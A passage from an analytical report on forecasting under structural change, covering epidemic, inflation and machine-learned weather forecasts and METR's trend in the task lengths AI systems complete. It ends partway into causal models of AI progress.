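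Other countries and diseases show a similar pattern. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* reports that the 90% intervals of a forecast hub's ensemble contained only 69% of case outcomes. Both the ensemble and people forecasting by judgement overshot the peak of July 2021, so the models' equations were not the only cause. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* reports that Australian forecasts also tended to overshoot peaks, although in the four-week examples the actual peaks fell within very wide intervals. For influenza hospital admissions, *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found that in the second season the US ensemble's 95% intervals contained 86% of outcomes one week ahead but only 78% four weeks ahead.

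People's behaviour makes turning points harder to forecast. An epidemic wave may end because people stay at home, perhaps partly in response to forecasts. Only three of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period.

### Inflation after a shift in the mean

In May 2021, the Bank of England expected inflation to rise only briefly above its 2% target. By November it expected a peak of around 5% the following April. In February 2022 it expected a peak of about 7.25%, and in May slightly over 10%. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in October 2022. By then the Bank had raised its forecast to just over 13%, which proved too high partly because the government had limited household energy bills. The US Federal Reserve also underestimated inflation. In December 2020 its policymakers' median forecast for 2021 was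 1.8%, and a year later their median forecast for 2022 was 2.6%. Inflation was above 5% in both years.

Some of the error came from events outside the models. Energy prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and no inflation model could have predicted the invasion. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024. He thought unusually large errors were probably inevitable in those years and noted that other forecasters had made similar ones, but he also found serious shortcomings in the Bank's main model. He recommended that the Bank publish alternative scenarios and drop its fan charts, which use shaded bands to show the probabilities of different outcomes. The Bank had based the width of those bands partly on its past errors, so decades of stable inflation tended to make them narrow.

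The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry had already explained why such errors tend to repeat. In work going back to the 1990s, they traced most systematic forecast failures to shifts in the mean of the data. A shift of this kind is one form of regime change, a change in the process that generates the data, after which relations fitted earlier no longer hold. A one-line model of quarterly inflation, x, illustrates the mechanism:

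x_next = μ + ρ(x − μ) + noise

Here μ is the long-run mean and ρ is the share of any departure from the mean that remains after one quarter. Take a mean of 2% and a ρ of 0.7, both estimated from a long stable period. Then let the true mean jump to 8%. Once inflation has settled there, the model's forecast for a year ahead is 2 + 0.7⁴ × 6, or about 3.4%. It is too low by about 4.6 percentage points, and it stays that way each quarter until the forecaster changes the model. In general, the average error h quarters ahead is

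(1 − ρ^h) × (new mean − old mean)

A change in ρ does much less harm. If ρ falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and the mean stays the same, the model's forecasts return to the mean too slowly. But inflation starts above the mean about as often as below it, so the errors average out to zero.

After the jump, a forecast of no change would be right on average. But in the stable period, its average squared error for forecasts a year ahead was 1.6 times the model's (the ratio is 2/(1 + ρ⁴)). A properly run out-of-sample test on those decades would therefore have favored the model that later failed, and more data from the stable period would only have made that choice look safer.

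Clements and Hendry studied ways to make forecasts more robust to shifts. For example, a forecaster can add recent errors to the next forecast, or model the change in inflation instead of its level. These methods do not predict a shift, but they help forecasts recover faster after one. When nothing has shifted, they add noise and make forecasts somewhat less accurate.

### The Lucas critique

Acting on a forecast can also cause the change that invalidates it. The economist Robert Lucas made this point in 1976 about models that governments used to choose policies. The relations in those models depended on people's expectations, which depended on the policy in force, so a new policy would change the relations.

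Suppose unemployment, u, depends on how far inflation, π, exceeds what people expected:

u = 5 − 0.5 × (π − expected π)

If people expect 2% inflation for many years, an economist who fits unemployment (u) to inflation (π) over those years will find u = 6 − 0.5π. The equation is accurate and would pass any test on held-out data from the period. It implies that a government could reduce unemployment to 3% by accepting 6% inflation. If the government tries this, unemployment falls to 3% at first, but returns to 5% as people come to expect 6% inflation.

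Holding back more data would not have exposed the problem, because people expected 2% throughout the data. An economist would need observations from a period with a different policy, or a model of how people form expectations. Lucas favoured models built on features he thought would survive a change of policy, such as people's preferences. An economist using such a model must still find out whether preferences are stable and whether the model describes them correctly.

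Energy prices and disrupted supplies caused much of the inflation of 2021 and 2022, so it was not mainly an example of the Lucas critique. A model may need protection against both outside shocks and the problem Lucas described, and the remedies differ. Adding recent errors to the next forecast helps after an outside shock, but it would not have helped the government in the example predict the effects of its own policy.

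### Storms the model had never seen

Weather researchers can deliberately leave gaps in a model's training data. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a machine-learned weather model could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event that is absent from the historical record.

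They trained FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the weather in steps of several hours, on five versions of the data for 1979 to 2015:

- all the data;
- the data without any sample in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5;
- the data with the same number of samples removed at random, keeping all the strong cyclones;
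- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific;
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

The version with random removals was a control, to check whether a poor result came only from having less data. Sun and colleagues trained each version five times from different random starting values, which gave 25 models. They tested the models on the 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018 to 2023, using 51 slightly different starting states for each storm.

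In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 mph in 24 hours. The models trained on all the data, and those trained with random data removed, predicted this fairly well but about a day late. In almost all of their forecasts, the pressure at the storm's centre fell below 970 hPa, the level of a Category 5 storm in these data. The models trained without strong cyclones predicted a moderate Category 3 storm. In every one of their forecasts, the storm weakened at first and its central pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

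The other storms gave the same result. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the models trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken towards strengths found in that data. The 255 forecasts started from different states and came from five separately trained networks, but the error did not show up as disagreement among them because all five networks had been trained on data with the same gap.

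The models trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others for global weather, for weaker cyclones and for the tracks of strong cyclones. Winds over a large area steer a cyclone, and those winds are not rare. Average scores would also have given a user no reason to prefer the version that could forecast Category 5 storms.

The models did learn something from storms elsewhere. Those trained without strong western Pacific cyclones still predicted that Category 5 storms there would intensify, often to below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 storms tested in that basin, they did about as well as models trained on all the data. This was not obvious in advance, because the inputs contain regional information that could have kept the network from applying what it learned in one ocean to another.

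The data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but these did not help the network. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released by condensing water, while storms at higher latitudes get theirs from temperature contrasts, and the relationship between wind and pressure also differs. Sun and colleagues conclude that the network can generalise between regions when the storms work in the same way.

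They also checked whether the pressure gradient and the effects of rotation were nearly in balance in the forecasts, as they are in real cyclones. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from models with and without strong cyclones in their training data both violated this balance, so the violation alone cannot explain why only one group failed.

Sun and colleagues studied one network and one kind of extreme event, but they expect the result to apply to similarly trained models. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines whether models can learn from other regions to forecast Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024. Newer models have better records on cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared three probabilistic machine-learned models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. One of the three, FGN, gave better probabilities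 for the location of about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they scored. It still tended to underestimate peak winds, and its ensemble had calibration errors.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents WeatherNext Cyclones, which its developers trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general atmospheric data. They report that it forecasts intensity better than specialised models do. Neither result contradicts Sun and colleagues, because these models were trained with the strong storms left in the data. The results show that a model can forecast rare storms well if it has trained on enough of them, but not how it would perform on a storm stronger than any on record.

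### How far data can bound a forecast

FourCastNet with and without strong cyclones amounts to two functions that nearly agree on ordinary weather and differ widely on Category 5 storms. Statisticians have a measure for this kind of disagreement. Choose a class of functions that the forecaster is willing to consider. The extrapolation uncertainty at a new point x is

ω(x) = the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)|

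over all pairs of functions f and g in the class that agree at every observed point. The definition leaves out noise in the data, so it measures what would stay unknown even with perfect observations.

Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed such a measure in 2025, and *Let Time Tell* (Cho, 2026) adapted it to forecasts from a single time series. The answer depends entirely on the class. Here d is the distance beyond the last observation.

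| Functions the forecaster allows | Largest possible disagreement at distance d |
|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0 |
| Any function with a slope between −L and L | 2Ld |
| Functions that never fall, with a slope of at most L | Ld |
| Functions that never fall, with no limit on slope | Unlimited |

If the function must be a straight line, two points determine it, so two lines that agree on the data agree everywhere. If only the slope is bounded, two functions that agree on the data can separate after the last observation, one rising at the maximum slope and the other falling at it, so the gap between them grows in proportion to the distance from that observation. If the only condition is that the function never falls, it can stay flat or jump to any height just after the last observation.

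The same approach works for the exponential and logistic curves from the beginning of this report. An exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a forecaster who allows only straight lines has no extrapolation uncertainty and forecasts about 21,300 for t = 10. The true value is 957. Suppose the forecaster instead assumes only that the quantity never shrinks and that its growth rate never exceeds 1 per unit of time. The quantity is 19.7 at t = 3, so at t = 10 it must lie between 19.7 and 19.7 × e⁷, or about 21,600. This range contains the true value, but its upper end is about 1,100 times its lower end, and even perfect measurements up to t = 3 could not narrow it.

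The forecaster can narrow the range only by assuming more, for example that growth slows gradually. If today's slope on the logarithmic scale is known and can change by at most C per unit of time, a forecast that extends this slope d units of time ahead can be off by at most ½Cd² in either direction on that scale. This range is narrower than the bounded-slope range at short distances, but it grows with the square of the distance.

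Cho uses a Gaussian process, the distribution over curves that Kennedy and O'Hagan used for model discrepancy. Its intervals widen as the forecast moves away from the data, unlike those of a method that commits to one trend. They remain finite only because Cho limits how complex the curve may be. Without a limit, one could take any curve that fits the data and add another that is 0 at every observed date and, say, 1,000 at the forecast date. The sum would fit the data just as well, but its forecast would be 1,000 higher.

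A second condition is that the relation stays the same. A factor such as energy prices or people's expectations may stay constant throughout the observed period and change afterwards, in which case the data contain no information about its effect. Cho considers such breaks more likely over longer horizons. He proposes checking the method on earlier dates where nothing changed, but success there cannot rule out a later break.

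Shen and Meinshausen found one case in which data can support predictions slightly beyond the range of recorded inputs. This can happen when random variation affects the input to a function instead of being added to its output. If patients told to take 10 mg of a drug actually take between 9 and 11 mg, their responses contain some information about the effect of 11 mg, although nobody was prescribed that dose. With suitable assumptions, a method that models the whole distribution of responses can use this information to extend the range of predictions about as far as the input varies. Cho notes that the method offers no advantage when the noise is added to the output, as it is in his own model.

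### "Escape from model-land" and the case for mechanisms

If data alone cannot bound a distant forecast, the assumption that bounds it needs some other justification. In "Escape from model-land" (2019), Thompson and Smith warn against relying on the model itself for that justification. They define model-land as a world in which all of a model's assumptions are true. In that world, the model's probabilities are correct, and running it more times makes them more precise. Decision-makers need a reason to believe that those probabilities also apply in the real world.

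Thompson and Smith describe two ways to get from a model's results to claims about the real world. For tasks like daily weather forecasting, forecasters can repeatedly compare the model with new outcomes. For tasks like climate projection, which extrapolate to unfamiliar conditions, they have to rely on expert judgement about how the model differs from reality. The IPCC made such a judgement in its 2013 report. If its models were perfect, their 5–95% range for warming by the end of the century would have a 90% chance of containing the actual warming, but the IPCC's experts called the range only "likely", which in its vocabulary means a probability of at least 66%.

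Scientists often extrapolate successfully when they understand the mechanism. In 1970 climate modellers had hardly any warming to fit. They relied instead on physicists' separate measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and most of the early projections turned out well. Hausfather and colleagues take this success as evidence that the models capture the processes behind long-term warming. In the terms of the previous table, a well-tested mechanism shrinks the class of functions, using evidence from outside the series being forecast.

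This reply is right about global temperature, but it holds only if the mechanism keeps working the same way in new circumstances and no other mechanism becomes important. FourCastNet's errors illustrate the first condition. Training on strong cyclones in one tropical ocean helped it forecast them in another, but training on equally low pressure at higher latitudes did not. The economist's equation for unemployment failed because the relation it described changed. The 1996 sea-level projection failed the second condition for ice, because a process that scientists barely understood became more important.

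Thompson and Smith's warning therefore applies most strongly where a forecast depends on an untested part of a model, even if the rest is well tested. Expert judgement about that part may be wrong, and there may be no record to check it against. But a forecaster can still identify the weakly tested process and judge how large its effect could become, instead of widening every interval by the same amount. Sea-level researchers now do something like this. According to Tulane University, current projections allow for a catastrophic collapse of ice sheets before 2100 as an uncertain, low-likelihood possibility.

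## Fitting a trend to the task lengths AI systems can complete

Forecasters of AI progress have no mechanism as well tested as the absorption of heat by carbon dioxide, so many extend a trend instead. The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In March 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. They found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

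Forecasts of the task lengths AI systems can complete use two models in sequence. A logistic curve converts each system's task results into a time horizon, and a straight line fitted to the logarithms of those horizons extends them to later dates. Statisticians have tested the curve on held-out data, but those tests provide little evidence about the line's accuracy.

### From task results to a time horizon

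METR's current task set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, times them, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For the 29% of tasks without a usable human time, it relies on an expert's estimate. Each AI system attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

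For each AI system, METR fits the curve

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. On the same curve, the 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February, had a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% time horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, the curve predicts success on 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

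METR calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's first published estimate for the preceding model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote in a January 2026 METR note that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

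These intervals show how much the result depends on which tasks are in the set. They are calculated as if the logistic curve and the human times were correct, so they leave out structural uncertainty.

### Changing the curve, the tasks and the clock

Alexander Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, written for METR and published in March 2026, examines what the intervals leave out. It focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, the system closest to the limit of the task set.

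AI systems occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few seconds. The logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so each one is penalized heavily, as a confident wrong forecast is under the logarithmic score. This flattens the whole fitted curve, which lowers the 80% time horizon and, for a strong system, raises the 50% one. Barry showed this by altering the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

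He also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. Some capped reliability at 99.5%, some used curves with thicker tails, and some assumed no particular shape. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable choices gave 50% time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% time horizons that differed by a factor of about 2.

To compare the curves, Barry removed all of one AI system's attempts at one family of related tasks, fitted each curve to the system's other attempts and predicted the missing results. He repeated this for every family. Leaving out whole families avoids testing a curve on tasks that are nearly the same as those it was fitted to. The most accurate was a logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI systems, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each adds more noise than information. Several other curves did about as well as METR's standard one.

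Barry then refitted the curve without the tasks whose statements and solutions are public. For most AI systems this changed the 50% time horizon by less than 10%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it cut it by 40%. Most of the difference came from a handful of public machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Claude Opus 4.5. Leakage of these tasks into the training data could explain this, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks did not suggest that the system had memorised them. Barry thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

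The human times are also noisy. He estimates that about 80% of timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be shorter than they appear, because a large overestimate can put a task at the top of the list. This tends to exaggerate the time horizons of the strongest systems.

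Barry could not remove the noise from the human times, so he added more and measured the effect. Doubling the variance of the noise raised the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by a little over half on average. He fitted a curve to this relation and extended it to zero noise, which gave 7 hours 38 minutes. This extrapolation is uncertain because the added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the time horizon.

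| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all AI systems | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

All of these values lie within METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours, but every change lowers the estimate. Forecasters who start from 12 hours should expect to overestimate more often than they underestimate.

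### Ten times as long, but how much harder?

METR's curve assumes that tasks become harder for AI systems in proportion to the logarithm of human time. A step from 3 to 30 minutes therefore counts as much as a step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f, that can bend but never fall:

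log odds of success = ability − β × f(log t)

Each AI system has its own ability, while β and f are the same for all of them. The fitted f rises almost steadily except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is, on average, hardly more difficult for an AI system than one that takes 3 minutes. An improvement in ability that would normally lengthen a system's time horizon a little can therefore move it across most of that range.

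Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They evaluated the predictions with proper scores under several weightings of the tasks, which gave 12 measures in all. Their two models both use this flexible curve but treat variation between tasks differently, and both beat the shared-slope logistic curve on every measure. Much of the gain came from AI systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the correction changes earlier points in the trend more than the latest ones.

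They also found that repeated attempts at a task are far from independent. If the logistic curve were right and the attempts were independent, a system's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual share is 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore give much less information than single attempts at eight tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar pattern for GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon on the original task set was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

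When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the AI systems' abilities to match METR's chart, the results were almost identical to METR's time horizons (R² = 0.996), which supports METR's trend. METR's straight line through the flat region apparently measures an AI system's overall ability well, even where it poorly estimates the length of task the system can do. The steady rise on METR's chart is therefore not just a product of how human time converts to difficulty.

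### Held-out tasks are not future dates

Barry and Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on task families left out of the fitting. But when either method predicts how GPT-5 will do on a missing family, it has already been fitted to GPT-5's results on the others. As in the earlier example of leaving out countries, this tests whether the curve can fill gaps in the existing results, not whether it can forecast new ones.

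Release dates do not enter these fits at all. If METR knew every existing time horizon exactly, the next system's would still be uncertain. To forecast it, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line:

log h = a + b × release date

The doubling time is log 2 divided by b. The fit treated each estimated time horizon h as exact and had an R² of 0.98 for the leading AI systems. This R² is less impressive than it looks, because time horizons had grown so much. If points are spread evenly along a line that rises by 12 doublings, an R² of 0.98 means they still typically miss the line by a factor of about 1.4.

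Misses of that size are consistent with very different forecasts. Suppose the time horizon was 19 minutes two years ago and is 5 hours today. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line could join those two points, but so could a curve that bends upwards or downwards.

| | Slowing | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 19 min | 19 min | 19 min |
| One year ago | 1 h 46 min | 1 h 15 min | 53 min |
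| Today | 5 h | 5 h | 5 h |
| One year from now | 7 h | 20 h | 57 h |

A year ago the curved paths differed from the steady one by a factor of 1.4, less than the factor of two that METR's error bars have usually covered in each direction, but a year from now the difference will be nearly a factor of three.

METR's real data are ambiguous in the same way. Ability can be modeled as a linear, quadratic or power-law function of release date, or as a curve that levels off. All four models fit the task results in the Time Horizon 1.1 data almost equally well, with a Brier score of about 0.067 each, but their forecasts diverge. Adding AI systems back to 2019 introduces a visible kink that is hard to fit with any single smooth curve, but this does not clearly distinguish between the four. Evidence from outside this series is therefore needed to support either an accelerating path, such as the one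 in the AI 2027 scenario, or one that levels off.

### A ceiling that the data soon passed

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, made the case for levelling off. They took the 15 leading AI systems in METR's original data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

h = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

Here d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The fitted curve's inflection point, where the time horizon gains the most minutes per month, is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. At that point, a logistic curve's percentage growth rate is half its early value.

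This S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. As Ge and colleagues discuss, the comparison favours the S-curve because it uses the data to which the curves were fitted and because the S-curve has an extra parameter. A logistic curve with a distant ceiling can reproduce an exponential almost exactly, so the best-fitting logistic can hardly do worse than the best-fitting exponential on the same data.

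The other reason is that Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the time horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Judging by the size of their errors, Ge and colleagues measured the time horizon in minutes. If a system's time horizon was 3 seconds, a forecast of 30 seconds is ten times too high but misses by less than half a minute. A forecast 10% too high for GPT-5 misses by almost 14 minutes, so it adds over 900 times as much to the squared error. A curve fitted in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few systems. Since METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the time horizon, logarithms are the better choice for finding a growth rate.

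The paper does not state the ceiling, but the inflection date allows a good estimate, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling on that date. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, lists values on METR's original task set of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. If the curve was between these two values at its inflection in June, its ceiling was between about 3 and 3.7 hours.

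METR had already published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same task set. That is above the ceiling, although the ceiling lies well inside the interval. Later comparisons have to account for the move to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11% (METR, 2026). Raising the ceiling by 55% puts it between about 4.8 and 5.7 hours.

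Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours is at least twice this adjusted ceiling. But its interval starts at 5 hours, and Barry's lowest estimate, 5 hours 9 minutes, is also within the adjusted range. That estimate uses only private tasks, corrects for noisy human times and caps reliability at 99.5%. In March, someone could therefore still have defended the S-curve. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. That is about three times the adjusted ceiling, and a correction of the size Barry found would not bring it down to that ceiling.

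The later measurements therefore count heavily against a single S-curve that bends in mid-2025, but not against one with a higher ceiling. METR calls a logistic curve a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and adds that small differences in the data can lead to wildly different ceilings. The second point is stronger, because we cannot tell from data collected before a slowdown where it will come, as the exponential and logistic curves at the start of this report showed.

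Ge and colleagues also propose a model that is harder to reject. It treats an AI system's time horizon as a product of its base ability and its ability to reason step by step, which developers began to train for explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024:

h = γ₁ × base(d) × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning(d))

Both base(d) and reasoning(d) are S-curves, and reasoning(d) is zero for systems without reasoning training. As one technology levels off, the next can keep the total growing. On this account, the exponential growth comes from a series of separate breakthroughs and will end if no new one arrives.

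The fitted base curve has its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the fitted reasoning curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2026. The model's forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then level off. METR's measurements with Time Horizon 1.1 ended in May, before the two forecasts diverge, so they cannot show which is more accurate.

Ge and colleagues' theorem about staggered S-curves is less helpful than their fitted model. The theorem concerns a plain product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points, whose growth rate can only fall over time, so it cannot explain why METR's series has grown faster since 2024. The fitted model can accelerate because it adds a reasoning term to 1, and that term is negligible at first but later outweighs the 1. The model's forecast after July 2026 depends on the assumption that reasoning is the last large improvement,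 and Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can settle whether another will follow.

### Where to start the line

A forecaster who accepts a straight line still has to choose which AI systems to fit it to. METR's original trend went back to GPT-2 in 2019 and had a doubling time of about seven months. On its newer task set, Time Horizon 1.1, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days for systems released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The choice has a large effect on a forecast that starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 320 minutes on the newer set. The last column gives the time from that starting point until the line reaches 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

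| Doubling time | Time horizon one year later | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days (close to the original trend) | 18 h | 2.8 years |
| 131 days | 37 h | 1.8 years |
| 89 days | 92 h | 1.2 years |

Measuring Claude Opus 4.5 perfectly would not remove this fivefold range. A confidence interval around any one line omits most of the range because it is calculated with that line's starting date fixed.

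If the process changed in 2024, perhaps because of training for reasoning, including older systems biases the slope, but dropping them makes it much less certain. Suppose six leading systems appear each year, their estimated task lengths have independent errors with a typical size of a factor of 1.5, and the true doubling time is 89 days. A line fitted to two years of data would usually give a doubling time between 78 and 104 days, while one fitted to a single year would usually give between 63 and 151 days. Halving the window multiplies the standard error of the growth rate by almost three, because there are fewer points and they are closer together.

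Real errors are partly shared across AI systems, because all the systems are tested on the same tasks and compared with the same human times. Most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so their lengths are estimated. In his METR note, Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. Suppose such an error doubles the measured time horizons of the newest systems. It would shorten the measured doubling time from 213 to 197 days in a seven-year record with 12 true doublings, but from 122 to 91 days in a one-year record with three, which is enough to make steady progress look like a new, faster trend.

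The task set also affects the slope. For systems released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the original tasks and 131 days on the new ones, although the systems' capabilities had not changed. The new tasks raised the estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Both changes made the trend line steeper.

Kwa considers the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, more important than the time horizon of any one system. He is right that the slope is better measured, but it poorly forecast the nine months after the 2025 paper. He reports that time horizons grew about sixfold in that period, while a seven-month doubling time implies 2.4-fold growth. The short window would have given a better forecast, though this is a single test over less than a year.

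Trends in other measures of progress also depend on the window. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes a METR investigation of Anthropic published that November. On a capability index that combines benchmark scores, METR found that the company's systems had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If that shift is real, a line fitted mostly to earlier systems would be too shallow. The index doesn't measure task length, however, so the doubling time may not have changed by the same factor.

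Unless the forecaster has a strong reason to prefer one window, reporting the forecast for several starting dates is safer than picking one and attaching an error bar. The forecaster should fix those dates before looking at the results, because trying windows until one gives a striking answer is another form of backtest overfitting.

### Past the end of the task set

Since May 2026, METR's chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with Time Horizon 1.1. To locate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. Lee notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of where its abilities ended. With no tasks over 30 hours and few near that length, the estimate depends increasingly on the slope of the fitted curve.

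For instance, suppose an AI system completes six of ten tasks that take a person 20 hours. With a slope of 0.6, the curve reaches 50% at 39 hours, which is an extrapolation because no task in the set is that long. If the system completes seven of the ten, the estimate rises to 82 hours. With a slope of 1, the estimates are 30 hours for six completed tasks and 47 hours for seven.

Longer tasks would help, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight relation between human time and difficulty should continue beyond the present tasks. The relation could have another flat stretch, where time horizons would jump without much change in ability, or a steep one, where they would appear to stall.

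METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

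That is only indirect evidence against the plateau soon after July that the staggered S-curves of Ge and colleagues predicted, because they fitted their model to the original tasks, and the move to Time Horizon 1.1 showed that new tasks can change both the level and the slope of the trend. A clean test would be to run AI systems from before and after July on the same long tasks.

The update also found that AI systems were weaker at tasks that require judgement. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, the AI systems scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A program can check most of the tasks behind METR's trend, and developers can train AI systems more easily on tasks of that kind. The trend may therefore be a good forecast for such tasks and a poor one for work whose success is hard to define.

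Even among tasks that a program can check, time horizons differ greatly between fields. In his METR note, Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons for software and computer use both double every seven months, a 40-fold gap means that computer use lags by about three years. Anyone forecasting another field has to estimate its lag separately and check that its growth rate is the same.

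The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that they are not the same for real research. It compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own internal work and finds that the length of task AI systems could complete at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. Data from real work are closer to what most users want to know than results on self-contained tasks. But a slope measured over four months is even less certain than the one-year slope in the example above.

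## Causal models of AI progress and the assumptions that drive them

Causal models forecast the inputs to AI progress and calculate the resulting capability. They include terms for factors such as a shortage of chips or AI systems that speed up AI research, so their forecasts can reflect changes in conditions that a trend line fitted to release dates would miss. But they require the forecaster to make many more assumptions, often with little data to support them.

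### From inputs to a date

Most of these models multiply training compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI system, by software efficiency, the capability developers get from each calculation. The product is called effective compute. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute an AI system would need to do a certain job, and then when developers will have that much.

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. If the job needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, developers will reach that level in log(10,000)/log(12), or 3.7 years. If the requirement could be anywhere from 100 to a million times today's level, the estimate ranges from 1.9 to 5.6 years. If training compute only doubles each year, the central estimate rises to 5.1 years. Monte Carlo simulation samples the uncertain requirement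 and growth rates to produce a distribution of dates.

Software efficiency itself depends on research. A common equation from the economics of growth is

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

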